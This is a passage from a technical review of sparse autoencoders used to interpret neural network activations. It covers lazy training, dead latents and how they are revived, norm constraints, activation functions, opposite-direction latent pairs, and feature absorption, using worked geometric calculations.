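Trained SAEs also reconstructed satellite data better than an SAE with a random decoder. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on vectors that each summarise a year of satellite data for a patch of ground 10 metres across. On one of their two datasets, 88 percent of a trained SAE's latents aligned with at most one of 20 groups of mapped concepts, such as water or cropland, whereas a typical dimension of the original vectors aligned with 12. An SAE with a frozen random decoder was just as selective, so Benson and colleagues attribute the selectivity to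 sparsity. But it left eight times as much variance unexplained as the trained SAEs did, compared with three to four times as much for Gemma.

A latent's apparent selectivity is weak evidence that its decoder direction is learned. Selectivity depends on when the latent fires, and the encoder can learn that even if the decoder direction never moves.

### The lazy-training hypothesis

The soft-frozen decoder came from an observation about normal training. Korznikov and colleagues followed a JumpReLU SAE and found that its explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 percent of training and 0.82 after 10 percent, close to the final 0.86. Most decoder directions were still near their initial directions. The cosine similarities between the two at 10 percent were near 0.8 according to the paper's text, but concentrated near 1.0 according to the histogram caption.

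Korznikov and colleagues propose that SAEs may be in a *lazy training* regime, a term from neural network theory for training that greatly reduces the loss through small changes to the weights. In this account, the encoder learns to choose well from a large stock of nearly random directions, and small adjustments provide the remaining improvement. The researchers say that they have not confirmed this mechanism.

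The observation covers only the first tenth of training, with no cosines reported for the end. Explained variance can plateau before the directions settle. If the cosine of 0.8 is right, a typical direction had already turned by 37 degrees with 90 percent of the steps still to come. The learning rate would allow a much larger turn. Adam moves each of the 2,304 coordinates by up to about 0.0002 per step, so fewer than 100 steps in a consistent direction could produce a 37-degree turn, and 5 percent of training is about 6,100 steps.

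Korznikov and colleagues argue theoretically that the soft-frozen decoder is very unlikely to align with features beyond chance. Each of its 73,728 directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which confines it to a spherical cap. In 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of these caps contains a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. From this they infer that the decoder's good scores must come from combining nearly random directions.

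The bound is correct, but it excludes only features that lie inside a cap, and a direction can align with a feature far outside its cap. Let *u* be a starting direction and *f* a feature perpendicular to it. The direction

v = 0.8u + 0.6f

has length one and a cosine of 0.8 with its start, so the constraint allows it. Its cosine with the feature is 0.6. Random cosines in this space have a standard deviation of 0.021, so 0.6 is far beyond anything chance would produce. The start closest to a given feature already has a cosine of about 0.1 with it, and from there a direction can reach 0.68.

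Several such directions together can also represent a feature much better than any one of them alone. If ten latents with unrelated starting directions all turn towards *f* in this way and fire equally, their 0.6 components along *f* add up to 6, while their random components add up to only about 2.5, so the sum has a cosine of 0.92 with *f*. The soft-frozen decoder's high explained variance is therefore compatible with a good deal of learning.

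The tighter limits fit this reading. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction can still reach 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to that start, and a limit of 0.9 allows 0.44. Explained variance rises from 0.43 with no movement to 0.69, 0.73 and 0.79 as the limit loosens to 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. Small turns therefore improve reconstruction a great deal, as the lazy-training hypothesis predicts. But the turns contain learned information, and the decoder is no longer random in the sense of the null model.

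It is less clear whether concepts end up in small groups of soft-frozen latents. If they did, letting a probe use five latents instead of one should narrow the gap between soft-frozen and normal SAEs. At layer 12 of Gemma, the gap for BatchTopK grew instead, with 0.849 for the normal SAE and 0.723 for the soft-frozen one.

### Testing for laziness

Anyone training an SAE can test directly whether training barely moved a latent by saving the initial decoder and computing the cosine between the latent's initial and final decoder directions. If the initial decoder is unavailable, a second run from independent random directions provides an indirect test.

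Suppose both runs are lazy, and one latent in each turns from its initial direction, *u* or *u′*, as far towards the same feature *f* as the 0.8 limit allows. The first ends at 0.8*u* + 0.6*f* and the second at 0.8*u′* + 0.6*f*. Since *u* and *u′* are unrelated to each other and to *f*, the cosine between the final directions is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If each run uses the latent that started closest to *f*, the cosine is about 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.46. Matching latents from two lazy runs should therefore have a cosine of roughly 0.35 to 0.5, even for features that both runs have found.

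The independence of the two runs is enough to give a firmer upper bound. The second run's starting direction *u′* is independent of the first run's final direction *v*, so their cosine is at most about 0.14, even for the closest pair. A direction within cosine 0.8 of *u′* can then have a cosine of at most about 0.7 with *v*. The same holds with the runs exchanged, so if two latents from independent isotropic starts match above 0.7, both have moved further than the soft-frozen decoder allows. Comparisons between seeds find such matches for part of the dictionary, so lazy training cannot describe those latents.

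A poor match is harder to interpret, because the latent may have stayed near its start or moved a long way to a different place in each run.

The test fails if the runs share their initial decoder. Two latents that barely moved from the same initial direction would match well without having learned anything, and two that never fired would match perfectly. The same problem affects comparisons between SAE types. Korznikov and colleagues, for good experimental reasons, gave all their models identical initializations, so some of the agreement between a TopK and a JumpReLU dictionary trained that way could come from the shared start. Drawing the initial directions for each run from the same activations causes a milder version of the problem, because those directions overlap more than isotropic ones would.

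Lazy training also changes the cosines within a single dictionary. If every latent is 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times a learned direction, a cosine of 0.5 between two learned directions becomes a cosine of 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18 between the decoder directions. So an isotropic start weakens real clusters without creating false ones. A start taken from the data has a less predictable effect, because its anisotropy adds to whatever the SAE learned.

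### Dead latents

A *dead latent* is one that never, or almost never, fires on the data. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens, and Korznikov and colleagues if it fires on fewer than one token in a million. In Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents were dead. They also cite an SAE trained by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

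One cause of dead latents is a mismatch between random starting directions and activations that occupy only part of the space. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the space activations occupy by their *effective rank*, the exponential of the entropy of their normalized singular values. Like the participation ratio, it is an effective number of dimensions. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60 percent of the full dimension, compared with about 90 percent for the residual stream (the running sum to which every layer adds). Across a published set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, those trained on activations with a lower effective rank tended to have more dead latents.

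This correlation could have other explanations, so Wang and colleagues also changed the initialization. They projected random decoder directions onto the axes along which the activations vary most, and set the encoder to the decoder's transpose. Within a certain range, the share of dead latents fell rapidly as they reduced the number of axes. For an SAE with one million latents on attention outputs, the new initialization combined with SparseAdam, a version of Adam for gradients that are mostly zero, reduced the share from 87 percent to below 1 percent, so initialization alone does not account for the whole drop.

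This mismatch may help identify latents that died early. If the activations fill only 60 percent of the dimensions, about 40 percent of a random direction's squared length lies outside their subspace. Training tends to remove this part from latents that fire, because it adds error to the reconstruction, but a latent that has never fired keeps all of it. With the projected start, dead latents lie in the same subspace as live ones, so they can't be identified this way. The appropriate null model then also draws its random directions from that subspace.

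### Reviving dead latents

Several methods revive dead latents during training, and each sets their directions in a different way. The geometric traces suggested here follow from the update rules, but ordinary training may erase them once a latent fires regularly.

*Resampling* replaces a dead latent's direction outright. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) pause training at set intervals and find the latents that have not fired recently. For each one, they pick an input with probability proportional to its squared loss, which favours inputs with a high loss. They set the latent's decoder direction to that input, scaled to length one, and give the encoder row the same direction with a smaller length. Finally, they reset the optimizer's state for that latent.

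A resampled latent therefore starts as a copy of one activation vector, which normally combines several features. Latents resampled from similar inputs start close together, so a tight cluster of rarely firing latents could reflect a kind of text that the SAE reconstructed badly when they were resampled. Resampled latents also share any direction common to most activations, which raises their cosine similarities with one another.

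*Ghost gradients*, from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), leave the direction in place and give it a gradient. For each input, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the reconstruction error of the normal SAE.
2. Pass the input through the dead latents alone, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU, so that every one of them has a positive output.
3. Combine their decoder directions with these outputs, and scale the result to half the length of the error.
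4. Add a loss for the difference between this result and the error, scaled to match the main reconstruction loss.

Because the exponential is never zero, all the dead latents receive gradients at once and turn towards the same error. This could leave them with a shared component, which would look like a loose cluster or a large eigenvalue in the dictionary's spectrum.

The effect may not be limited to dead latents. A later note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, describes a bug that marked every latent as dead during the first steps of training. All of them therefore received ghost gradients at first, which improved the training loss. The note also reports that ghost gradients helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones.

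Gao and colleagues use an *auxiliary loss* that is more selective. After flagging the dead latents, they keep the 512 with the largest encoder outputs on each input and use these to reconstruct the normal SAE's error e. If the result is ê, the full loss becomes

L + α‖e − ê‖², with α typically 1/32.

The dead latents compete for these places, so they can specialise in different errors and are less likely to share a direction than with ghost gradients. But 512 of them are used together on each input, while the main SAE may use only 32 latents. Their directions may therefore suit a dense combination better than a sparse one, at least until they return to normal training. With this loss and the transposed initialisation, only 7 percent of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

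The Kempner Institute's *Handling Dead Codes in SAEs* describes a simpler loss that raises the encoder outputs of latents that did not fire in the current batch. Raising these outputs, averaged over many inputs, pushes the encoder rows of all dead latents in the same direction, towards the average input. Their decoder directions do not change until they fire. Any shared pattern would therefore appear first in the encoder, where a study of decoder geometry would miss it.

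Some training recipes don't need to revive dead latents. A later training guide on the Transformer Circuits Thread uses neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because fewer than 1 percent of latents were dead at the end of training.

### Filtering before measuring

Dead latents with random directions make a dictionary look more like the isotropic null model. Suppose the live latents of a dictionary in 768 dimensions are strongly anisotropic, with a participation ratio of 50. If a share *q* of all latents is dead and isotropic, the participation ratio of the whole dictionary is given by

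1/PR = (1 − q)²/50 + (1 − (1 − q)²)/768.

With half the latents dead, the ratio rises to 167. With 90 percent dead, it is about 670, close to the maximum of 768. Measuring this dictionary as a whole would show an almost even spectrum, although the live latents occupy a small part of the space.

Dead latents also lower the average cosine to the nearest neighbour and the share of latents in clusters. They lower the share of latents that reappear in another run if the two runs are initialized independently, but raise it if both have the same initialization. Revived latents that still rarely fire may instead add clusters.

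A researcher should therefore measure how often each latent fires and remove the dead ones before computing any geometric statistic. The null model must use the number of remaining latents for *F*. The sample of text must be large enough to distinguish a dead latent from a rare one. A latent that fires on average once in a million tokens has about a 37 percent chance of not firing in a sample of one million, but almost no chance of this in a sample of 10 million. Repeating the measurement with several firing-rate cut-offs is also worthwhile, since a pattern that depends on the rarest latents will change with the cut-off.

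An analysis that uses only decoder weights can't include this step. The filter also doesn't remove lazy latents, which fire normally but keep much of their random initial direction.

### Aligned directions that do not fire

A latent can also fire regularly without firing for the feature its decoder direction matches. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* examines this in a small network that compresses 32 planted features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. It trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and found the best-matching decoder direction for each feature. It then presented each feature alone, 500 times, and recorded whether the matching latent fired.

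In the first experiment, with *k* = 13, the matching latent never fired for 17 of the 22 features (77 percent). Some of the 17 are poor matches, and the paper identifies only one, with a cosine of 0.92, that passes the usual test for recovery, a cosine of at least 0.90. The abstract nevertheless describes all 17 as passing. In a rerun with stricter control of the computation, 18 features passed with *k* = 13, and the matching latent never fired for three of them. With *k* = 4, all 22 passed, and the matching latent never fired for two.

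Those two silent matches had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. They occurred because the network had stored some features in opposite directions, which superposition can produce. The SAE learned one decoder direction for each such pair. Its latent fired whenever one feature was present and never for the other, because the encoder passes only positive values. The matching score ignores sign, so the same latent counted as recovering both features.

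This explains all five silent matches in the rerun. A signed cosine would have excluded them, since the true values were close to −1. There is much weaker evidence that a latent can stay silent for a feature when its decoder direction matches that feature with the correct sign. The evidence is mainly borderline cases near the 0.90 threshold, one of which passed or failed depending on the operating system. In these cases, other latents probably took the *k* places.

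The opposite pairs still matter for decoder geometry because the dictionary contains one direction where the network has two features, so a count of directions or a map of neighbours misses one of the features. The unused side of the direction still affects the output. In the study, subtracting the decoder direction from the activation raised the missing feature's output, with little change to the others.

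The same study tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. It estimated each concept's direction from the difference in average activation between the two sets. Only seven concepts had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the estimated direction, and for one of these the latent never fired on the positive prompts. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

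A more widespread problem was that some decoder directions were the best match for several unrelated concepts. One of them matched eight, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with cosines of magnitude 0.30 to 0.70, some positive and some negative. Its latent may respond to something the prompts for these concepts share, or the estimated concept directions may have a common component unrelated to the concepts. The cosines alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

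## Norm constraints, sparsity rules and activation functions

Even a latent that fires regularly and has turned far from its random initialization is trained under rules the experimenter chose. These rules set the allowed length of decoder columns, the loss penalty for active latents, and the values activations can take. Each can shape the decoder directions or change the statistics that researchers compute from them.

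### The scale freedom

A latent contributes zᵢvᵢ to the reconstruction. If its decoder column grows by a factor *c* and its activation shrinks by the same factor, the contribution stays the same:

(zᵢ/c)(c vᵢ) = zᵢvᵢ.

This trade is exact with a ReLU encoder, because dividing a latent's encoder row and bias by *c* divides its output by *c*. The latent's L1 penalty falls from λzᵢ to λzᵢ/c. With *c* = 100, the penalty drops by 99 percent, but the same latents still fire on the same inputs.

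A penalty on the number of active latents, as in JumpReLU, does not reward shrinking activations, since rescaling a latent together with its threshold leaves the count unchanged. TopK compares activations with one another, so shrinking one latent's activations makes it rank among the top *k* less often. Scaling all latents by the same factor does not change which ones are selected.

The usual cure for the L1 version is to reset every column to length one after each step. An implementation can also remove the radial part of the gradient *g*, the part that points along the column itself:

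g′ = g − (g·vᵢ)vᵢ.

With an L1 penalty, the radial part of the gradient has a consistent sign. If an active latent has the best activation for a given decoder, the derivative of the loss with respect to zᵢ is zero, which gives e·vᵢ = λ/2, where *e* is the reconstruction error. The error then has a positive component along vᵢ whenever the latent fires, so each gradient step would lengthen the column. In plain gradient descent, resetting the length undoes this. Adam, however, divides each coordinate by the typical size of its recent gradients, which turns a steady radial gradient into a step of similar size in every coordinate. That step is not parallel to vᵢ, so it would turn the direction slightly towards a diagonal of the coordinate system, whatever the data contain. Removing the radial part before the Adam step prevents this.

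The other fix leaves the column lengths free and multiplies each penalty term by the corresponding length, so the penalty becomes λ‖vᵢ‖zᵢ instead of λzᵢ and the factor *c* cancels. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, credits unit-length columns to Bricken and colleagues and the weighted penalty to Templeton and colleagues, and proves that both problems have the same optimal solutions up to scaling. He infers that the improvements Templeton and colleagues saw after changing the penalty came from easier optimization. The proof also holds with a ReLU encoder, but it covers only optimal solutions. Real training runs can stop at different solutions, so the choice of fix could still affect the learned directions.

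The two cures leave different information in the column lengths. Unit-length columns leave none, and the activations carry all the information about strength. With the weighted penalty, the lengths vary but the loss does not determine them. In gradient descent with very small steps, the quantity

‖vᵢ‖² − ‖wᵢ‖² − bᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the latent's encoder row and bᵢ its encoder bias, keeps its initial value throughout training. A long column may therefore reflect nothing more than a long start. Only the product ‖vᵢ‖zᵢ measures how much the latent contributes.

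Dorrell's analysis uses a different penalty, which sums each latent's squared column length and the square of its total activation over the dataset. The scaling that minimizes this penalty makes these two quantities equal, so a long column belongs to a heavily used latent.

### Statistics that depend on column length

Cosines ignore column length, but leverage and the spectrum do not. Multiplying one column by *c* changes its leverage from hᵢ to

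c²hᵢ / (1 + (c² − 1)hᵢ).

In a dictionary with 16,384 latents and 768 dimensions, the average leverage is 0.047. Doubling the length of a typical column raises its leverage to 0.16, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 0.83. Since the leverages add up to *d*, the other latents' leverages must fall.

Unequal vector lengths can make a random dictionary look structured. If half of 16,384 isotropic directions have length one and the other half length two, the ratio *R*, which compares a dictionary's lowest achievable cross-talk with the theoretical floor, rises from almost exactly 1 to about 1.54, even though the cosines are unchanged. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018 for 40 released decoder matrices. According to its abstract, 16 of these are output matrices from a language model's own feed-forward layers rather than SAE decoders. No rule normally holds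 the columns of such matrices at one length.

A comparison with random codes is therefore fair only if the experimenter normalizes both in the same way. Even the small variation in length among Gaussian random vectors matters near the floor. If the columns keep their natural lengths, the average ratio is exactly *d*/(*d* − 2), which is 1.042 in 50 dimensions. The paper's value for 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, 1.0187, is close to what unit-length columns give. In 576 dimensions, the smallest width among the released matrices, unnormalized Gaussian columns would average 1.0035. Their excess over 1 would be more than half that of the lowest released ratio.

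Unit length also makes every latent count equally in the spectrum, however often it fires. Weighting each direction by its latent's mean squared activation comes closer to the spread of the actual reconstructions, though it ignores which latents fire together. If ten latents out of 16,384 have mean squared activations 1,000 times those of the rest, they supply 0.06 percent of the total in the unit-length spectrum and 38 percent in the weighted one. The same dictionary can therefore have an even unit-length spectrum and a very uneven weighted one.

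### Which cosines the L1 penalty allows

The penalty itself also constrains cosines, to an extent that depends on the data. Dorrell derives a condition that every local optimum of the L1 problem must meet. For two latents, take the inputs on which latent 1 is off, and divide latent 2's activation by its overall mean. If the result ranges from *a* to *A*, the cosine between the two decoder directions must satisfy

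1 − A ≤ cosine ≤ 1 − a.

This condition doesn't rule anything out for most pairs of sparse latents. Both latents are off on many inputs, so *a* is 0. A latent that fires on 1 percent of tokens has an average active value 100 times its mean, so *A* is large as long as the latent often fires alone. The condition matters when the two latents are never both off, because *a* is positive and the cosine can't be close to 1. It is strictest when one latent fires only if the other does, which is the situation behind feature absorption.

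Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text like its training data. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, mostly because one latent fired only when another did. Sparse latents pass the test easily, so the absence of violations on ordinary text is weak evidence that the penalty shaped those cosines.

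### Two latents for one signed quantity

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK all keep activations at zero or above, so a latent can move the reconstruction only one way along its decoder direction. Suppose the model represents a signed quantity *s* as *s* times a feature direction *f*. A single latent along *f* can reconstruct only the values on one side of the SAE's bias. The SAE could place the bias at the lowest value of *s*, but the latent would then fire on almost every input. It could instead use two latents, along *f* and −*f*, whose decoder directions have a cosine of −1.

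Dorrell derives the optimal solution for one-dimensional data. When the L1 penalty has a very small weight, the SAE reconstructs every value, and the penalty for an input is the distance between its value *s* and the bias. Setting the bias to the median minimizes the sum of these distances, so the SAE needs one latent for each side of the median that contains data. If more than half the inputs share the lowest value, for example because the property is usually absent, the median is that value and one latent is enough. Otherwise the optimum has two opposite latents, each active on at most half the inputs. Adding a third latent for a distant clump of values doesn't lower the loss.

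*AbsTopK* (2025) makes the same point about concepts that have two poles, such as sentiment, and adds that an SAE may instead lose one pole. To fix this, it keeps the *k* activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that splitting by sign doubles the number of latents for each such concept, and instead uses learned thresholds on both sides of zero.

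Latents that fire often tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, mainly in published JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They compared each latent with every other latent, multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder vectors by that of the two decoder vectors, and took the largest product as the latent's antipodality score. Most latents that fired on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9, which requires both cosines to exceed 0.9 in absolute value. Two nearly identical latents could also score this high, but scores near 1 occurred only when both cosines were close to −1. The same trend appeared in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma.

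Two opposite latents can represent one quantity together. At layer 25 of Gemma, the combined activation of one such pair closely tracked the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain its next-token prediction is. Another recurring pair covered most of the first principal component of the activations, and changing the dictionary size or L0 did not remove it.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether dense latents come from SAE training. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from layer 25's activations and trained new TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on what remained. Very few dense latents formed, but many still formed when they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. This supports their view that the activations themselves contain dense signals, although the control matched only the number of latents, not the amount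 of variance removed.

A line along which activations vary in both directions can be inherited from the model, while the sign rule splits it into two decoder directions. The experiment therefore does not show that the model has two separate features for each pair. Dorrell, citing Sun and colleagues, says that the pairs disappear when an SAE selects latents by absolute value and keeps their signs. This comparison is relevant because it changes the rule without changing the model. However, the antipodality scores that Sun and colleagues plot are all for SAEs with non-negative activations.

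An opposite pair, *v* and −*v*, affects a geometric measurement differently depending on whether the measurement uses sign. A search for the closest match to one member by signed cosine never returns the other, while a search by absolute cosine always does. Replacing −*v* with *v* leaves leverage and the spectrum unchanged, so the pair counts as a duplicate, and each member's leverage is at most one half, however isolated their shared line is. A cosine of −0.9 is clear evidence against the isotropic null model, but the sign rule can produce it without two features that have opposite meanings.

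### Encoders as projections

Hindupur and colleagues give a common description of what activation functions do. An encoder first computes a vector *u* of raw scores, one for each latent. The activation function then replaces *u* with the nearest point in some permitted set 𝒮:

g(u) = the π in 𝒮 that minimizes ‖π − u‖².

For ReLU, 𝒮 contains all non-negative vectors, and the nearest one to *u* sets each negative score to zero. For TopK, 𝒮 contains the non-negative vectors with at most *k* non-zero entries. Keeping a positive score uᵢ reduces the squared distance by uᵢ², so the nearest point keeps the *k* largest positive scores. JumpReLU combines two projections. The first applies a ReLU to each score minus its threshold, and the second projects onto vectors of zeros and ones to add the threshold back for each latent that fires.

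The permitted set and the linear step before it together give ReLU and JumpReLU latents their half-spaces and TopK latents their wedges. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) gives the exact condition under which a single ReLU latent can fire on all examples of a concept and nothing else. The convex hull of the concept's examples must not touch the convex hull of all the other data, where the *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and every line segment between any two points in the region. If a concept is surrounded by others, no amount of SAE training will let a single ReLU latent isolate it.

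A TopK latent fires when its score ranks among the *k* highest. If the encoder has no bias apart from the initial centring, doubling the length of a centred input doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so which latents fire depends only on the input's direction from the centre. TopK therefore suits concepts that differ in angle but can't separate two that differ only in distance from the centre. Fixing *k* also assumes that every concept needs the same number of active latents.

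These are assumptions about concepts that each have their own latent. Hindupur and colleagues showed experimentally that an SAE can reconstruct data well even when its latents mix concepts. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs alongside their own design, SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance between the input and learned points. SpaDE's activations always sum to one, but the number of active latents can vary.

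The first experiment used six round clusters in a plane, with one million points in each. Their centres were 60 degrees apart and alternated between distances 1 and 3 from the origin. Each SAE had 128 latents. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that fall in the cluster) and recall (the share of the cluster's points on which it fires). ReLU and JumpReLU reached a perfect score of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, although its best latent captured the outer cluster quite well. SpaDE reached 1 on both.

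The layout explains most of this. An inner centre lies at distance 1 along its own direction, and the two neighbouring outer centres lie at 3 × cos 60° = 1.5 along it. A latent that points straight at the inner cluster and fires on it therefore also fires on both neighbours, which gives a precision of one third and an F1 of 0.5. A boundary tilted by 30 degrees would include only one neighbour and score about 0.67. No half-plane can score perfectly, and the rest of the shortfall comes from the particular half-planes that training produces, probably because a latent that points straight at the cluster also helps to reconstruct it.

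All four SAEs ended with similar reconstruction errors, so comparing those errors would not have revealed the failure. TopK did have a lower error at high values of *k*, which Hindupur and colleagues attribute to its using two latents as perpendicular axes for all the data. Those two directions do not reflect the six clusters.

The second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions and had roughly equal total variance. Each SAE had 512 latents. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only once *k* exceeded the cluster's dimension. The six-dimensional cluster needed *k* = 8 because the experiment tested only powers of two. The other SAEs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and explained at least 80 percent of the variance in nearly all of the clusters. At high L0, however, some ReLU and JumpReLU latents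 fired together across different clusters.

TopK used about the same number of latents on every cluster. With *k* = 64, it would use about 64 directions to describe six-dimensional variation, and at most six of them can be mutually perpendicular within that subspace. Closely spaced decoder directions could therefore result from the choice of *k*. This is an inference from the activation counts, since the experiment's main results cover firing and reconstruction, not the cosines between decoder directions.

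Hindupur and colleagues also used two trained networks. One was a two-layer transformer that they trained on sentences from an artificial English grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. The parts of speech differed in how many dimensions it took to capture 99 percent of their variance, and TopK needed different values of *k* to reconstruct them well. ReLU and JumpReLU had lower F1 scores than SpaDE, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech.

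The other network was DINOv2, an image model, with ten classes of photographs as the concepts. SpaDE had the highest F1 on every class and a perfect score on a few, such as French horns and gas pumps. Scores for ReLU and JumpReLU varied between classes, which Hindupur and colleagues interpret as differences in how linearly separable the classes are. This is partly circular, because they infer separability from the scores it is meant to explain. The SAEs also had only 200 latents, fewer than the model's 768 dimensions, and the classes were mutually exclusive, whereas many features of a language model can be active together.

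### Effects on any data and on particular data

The scale freedom and the dependence of leverage on column length would affect even an SAE trained on pure noise. The shape of a latent's firing region and the number of latents that TopK keeps are also fixed in advance. An experimenter can deal with column length by normalizing, without retraining or knowing what the activations represent.

Pairs of latents pointing in opposite directions form only if activations vary both ways around their median along some line, on a large share of inputs. A model with random weights could also meet this condition, so finding pairs in both a trained and a random model would not show whether the trained model learned the line. Retraining the autoencoder on the same activations with signed latents tests whether the pair comes from the rule that latents can't be negative. If one latent replaces the pair and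 lies along the same line, the rule caused the autoencoder to use two latents for that line.

The failures that Hindupur and colleagues found occur only on more specific kinds of data. ReLU's half-spaces cause trouble when a concept lies among others, and TopK's fixed *k* does harm when concepts differ in dimension. They did not train BatchTopK SAEs, which relax the fixed count but still rank latents against one another. Comparing BatchTopK with TopK on the same activations, at the same average L0, would show how much of a crowded family depends on giving every input the same number of latents.

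## Feature absorption and the mixing of correlated features

Sparsity can pull decoder directions together when their concepts occur together in the text. For example, every poodle is a dog, and the word "short" always starts with S. In such cases, an SAE can activate fewer latents by building the general feature into the specific feature's latent. The two decoder directions then overlap, even if the model's own features are perpendicular.

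### The smallest case

If a parent feature *p* and a child feature *c* are perpendicular unit vectors, and *c* is present only when *p* is, then each activation vector is 0, *p* or *p* + *c*. Two different dictionaries reconstruct all three exactly.

| Input | Dictionary with *p* and *c* | Dictionary with *p* and (*p* + *c*)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | One latent, L1 cost 1 | One latent, L1 cost 1 |
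| *p* + *c* | Two latents, L1 cost 2 | One latent, L1 cost √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The L1 penalty favours the second dictionary. Under TopK, the second dictionary uses one of the *k* places instead of two, which leaves room for another latent.

The cosine between the two decoder directions is 0 in the first dictionary and 1/√2, or 0.71, in the second. If we add another child that is perpendicular to both features, occurs only with the parent, and never occurs with the first child, the two absorbed directions, (*p* + *c*₁)/√2 and (*p* + *c*₂)/√2, have a cosine of 0.5. The three decoder directions then form a cluster, even though the underlying features are perpendicular.

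This cluster fails both tests for its source because it depends on both the sparsity rule and the data. Without the sparsity rule, there is no reason to prefer the second dictionary, since reconstruction alone doesn't favor it. The data matters because the second dictionary can't reconstruct *c* on its own and loses its advantage if *c* often occurs without *p*. SAE training therefore induces the overlap only because the concepts really do co-occur. The three concepts belong together in the text, but it would be wrong to infer from the cluster that the model's directions for them do too.

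The cosines of 0.71 and 0.5 assume that parent and child are equally strong. If the parent has strength 1 and the child strength *b*, the absorbed direction is (*p* + *bc*)/√(1 + *b*²), which changes both the geometry and the saving:

| Child's strength *b* | Parent–child cosine | Sibling cosine | L1 cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
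| 4 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The penalty therefore favors absorption most when the child feature is much stronger than the parent, which is also when absorption changes the cosines least.

### The definition and the proof

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the effect *feature absorption* and described it as a harmful variant of feature splitting. In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". The paper treats this as mostly harmless because both latents are easy to find and describe. In absorption, a latent seems to track a general concept but fails to fire on some arbitrary-looking cases. A more specific latent fires on those cases instead and supplies the general concept's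 direction.

Their proof covers every degree of absorption between none and full. With δ for the degree, the parent's latent has encoder row *p* − δ*c* and decoder direction *p*, while the child's latent has encoder row *c* and decoder direction *c* + δ*p*. On the input *p* + *c*, the parent's latent fires at 1 − δ and the child's at 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)*p* + (*c* + δ*p*) = *p* + *c*,

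which is exact for any δ. The L1 cost is 2 − δ, so the average cost falls steadily as absorption increases, at a rate equal to the probability that parent and child occur together.

The decoder directions in this proof are not all of length one, because *c* + δ*p* grows with δ. That gives full absorption a cost of 1 instead of √2. With unit length, the child's latent must fire at √(1 + δ²), and the cost becomes

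1 − δ + √(1 + δ²).

This also falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1, so the conclusion holds with a smaller saving.

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, each latent learned one of them. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still learned a separate latent for each of the other two features.

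Two variations gave partial absorption. In the first, the parent's strength varied from input to input. When both features had strength 1, the child's latent fired at 1.27 and the parent's at 0.22. These values fit the unit-length formula with δ = 0.78, which implies a parent–child cosine of 0.61. Partial absorption helps here because the parent's latent can add *p* when the parent is strong but cannot remove it when the parent is weak. At a parent strength of 0.75, the parent's latent did not fire.

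In the second variation, 5 percent of the child's occurrences came without the parent. The activations of 1.05 and 0.67 imply δ = 0.33 and a cosine of 0.31. So even a small share of exceptions cuts the overlap by half or more, at least in this small example.

Feature absorption also occurred in a BatchTopK SAE, which was trained without an L1 penalty. The SAE had 12 features to learn and was limited to an average of two latents per input. Given the experiment's firing probabilities, representing every feature separately takes 2.14 latents on average. Fully absorbing the one child feature lowers this to 1.90, just under the limit.

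### First letters in Gemma

The full set of features in a real model is unknown, so Chanin and colleagues chose a concept with known labels, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with several words and their first letters, followed by another word whose first letter it had to give. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, and compared it with the best-matching latent in each SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. They used SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

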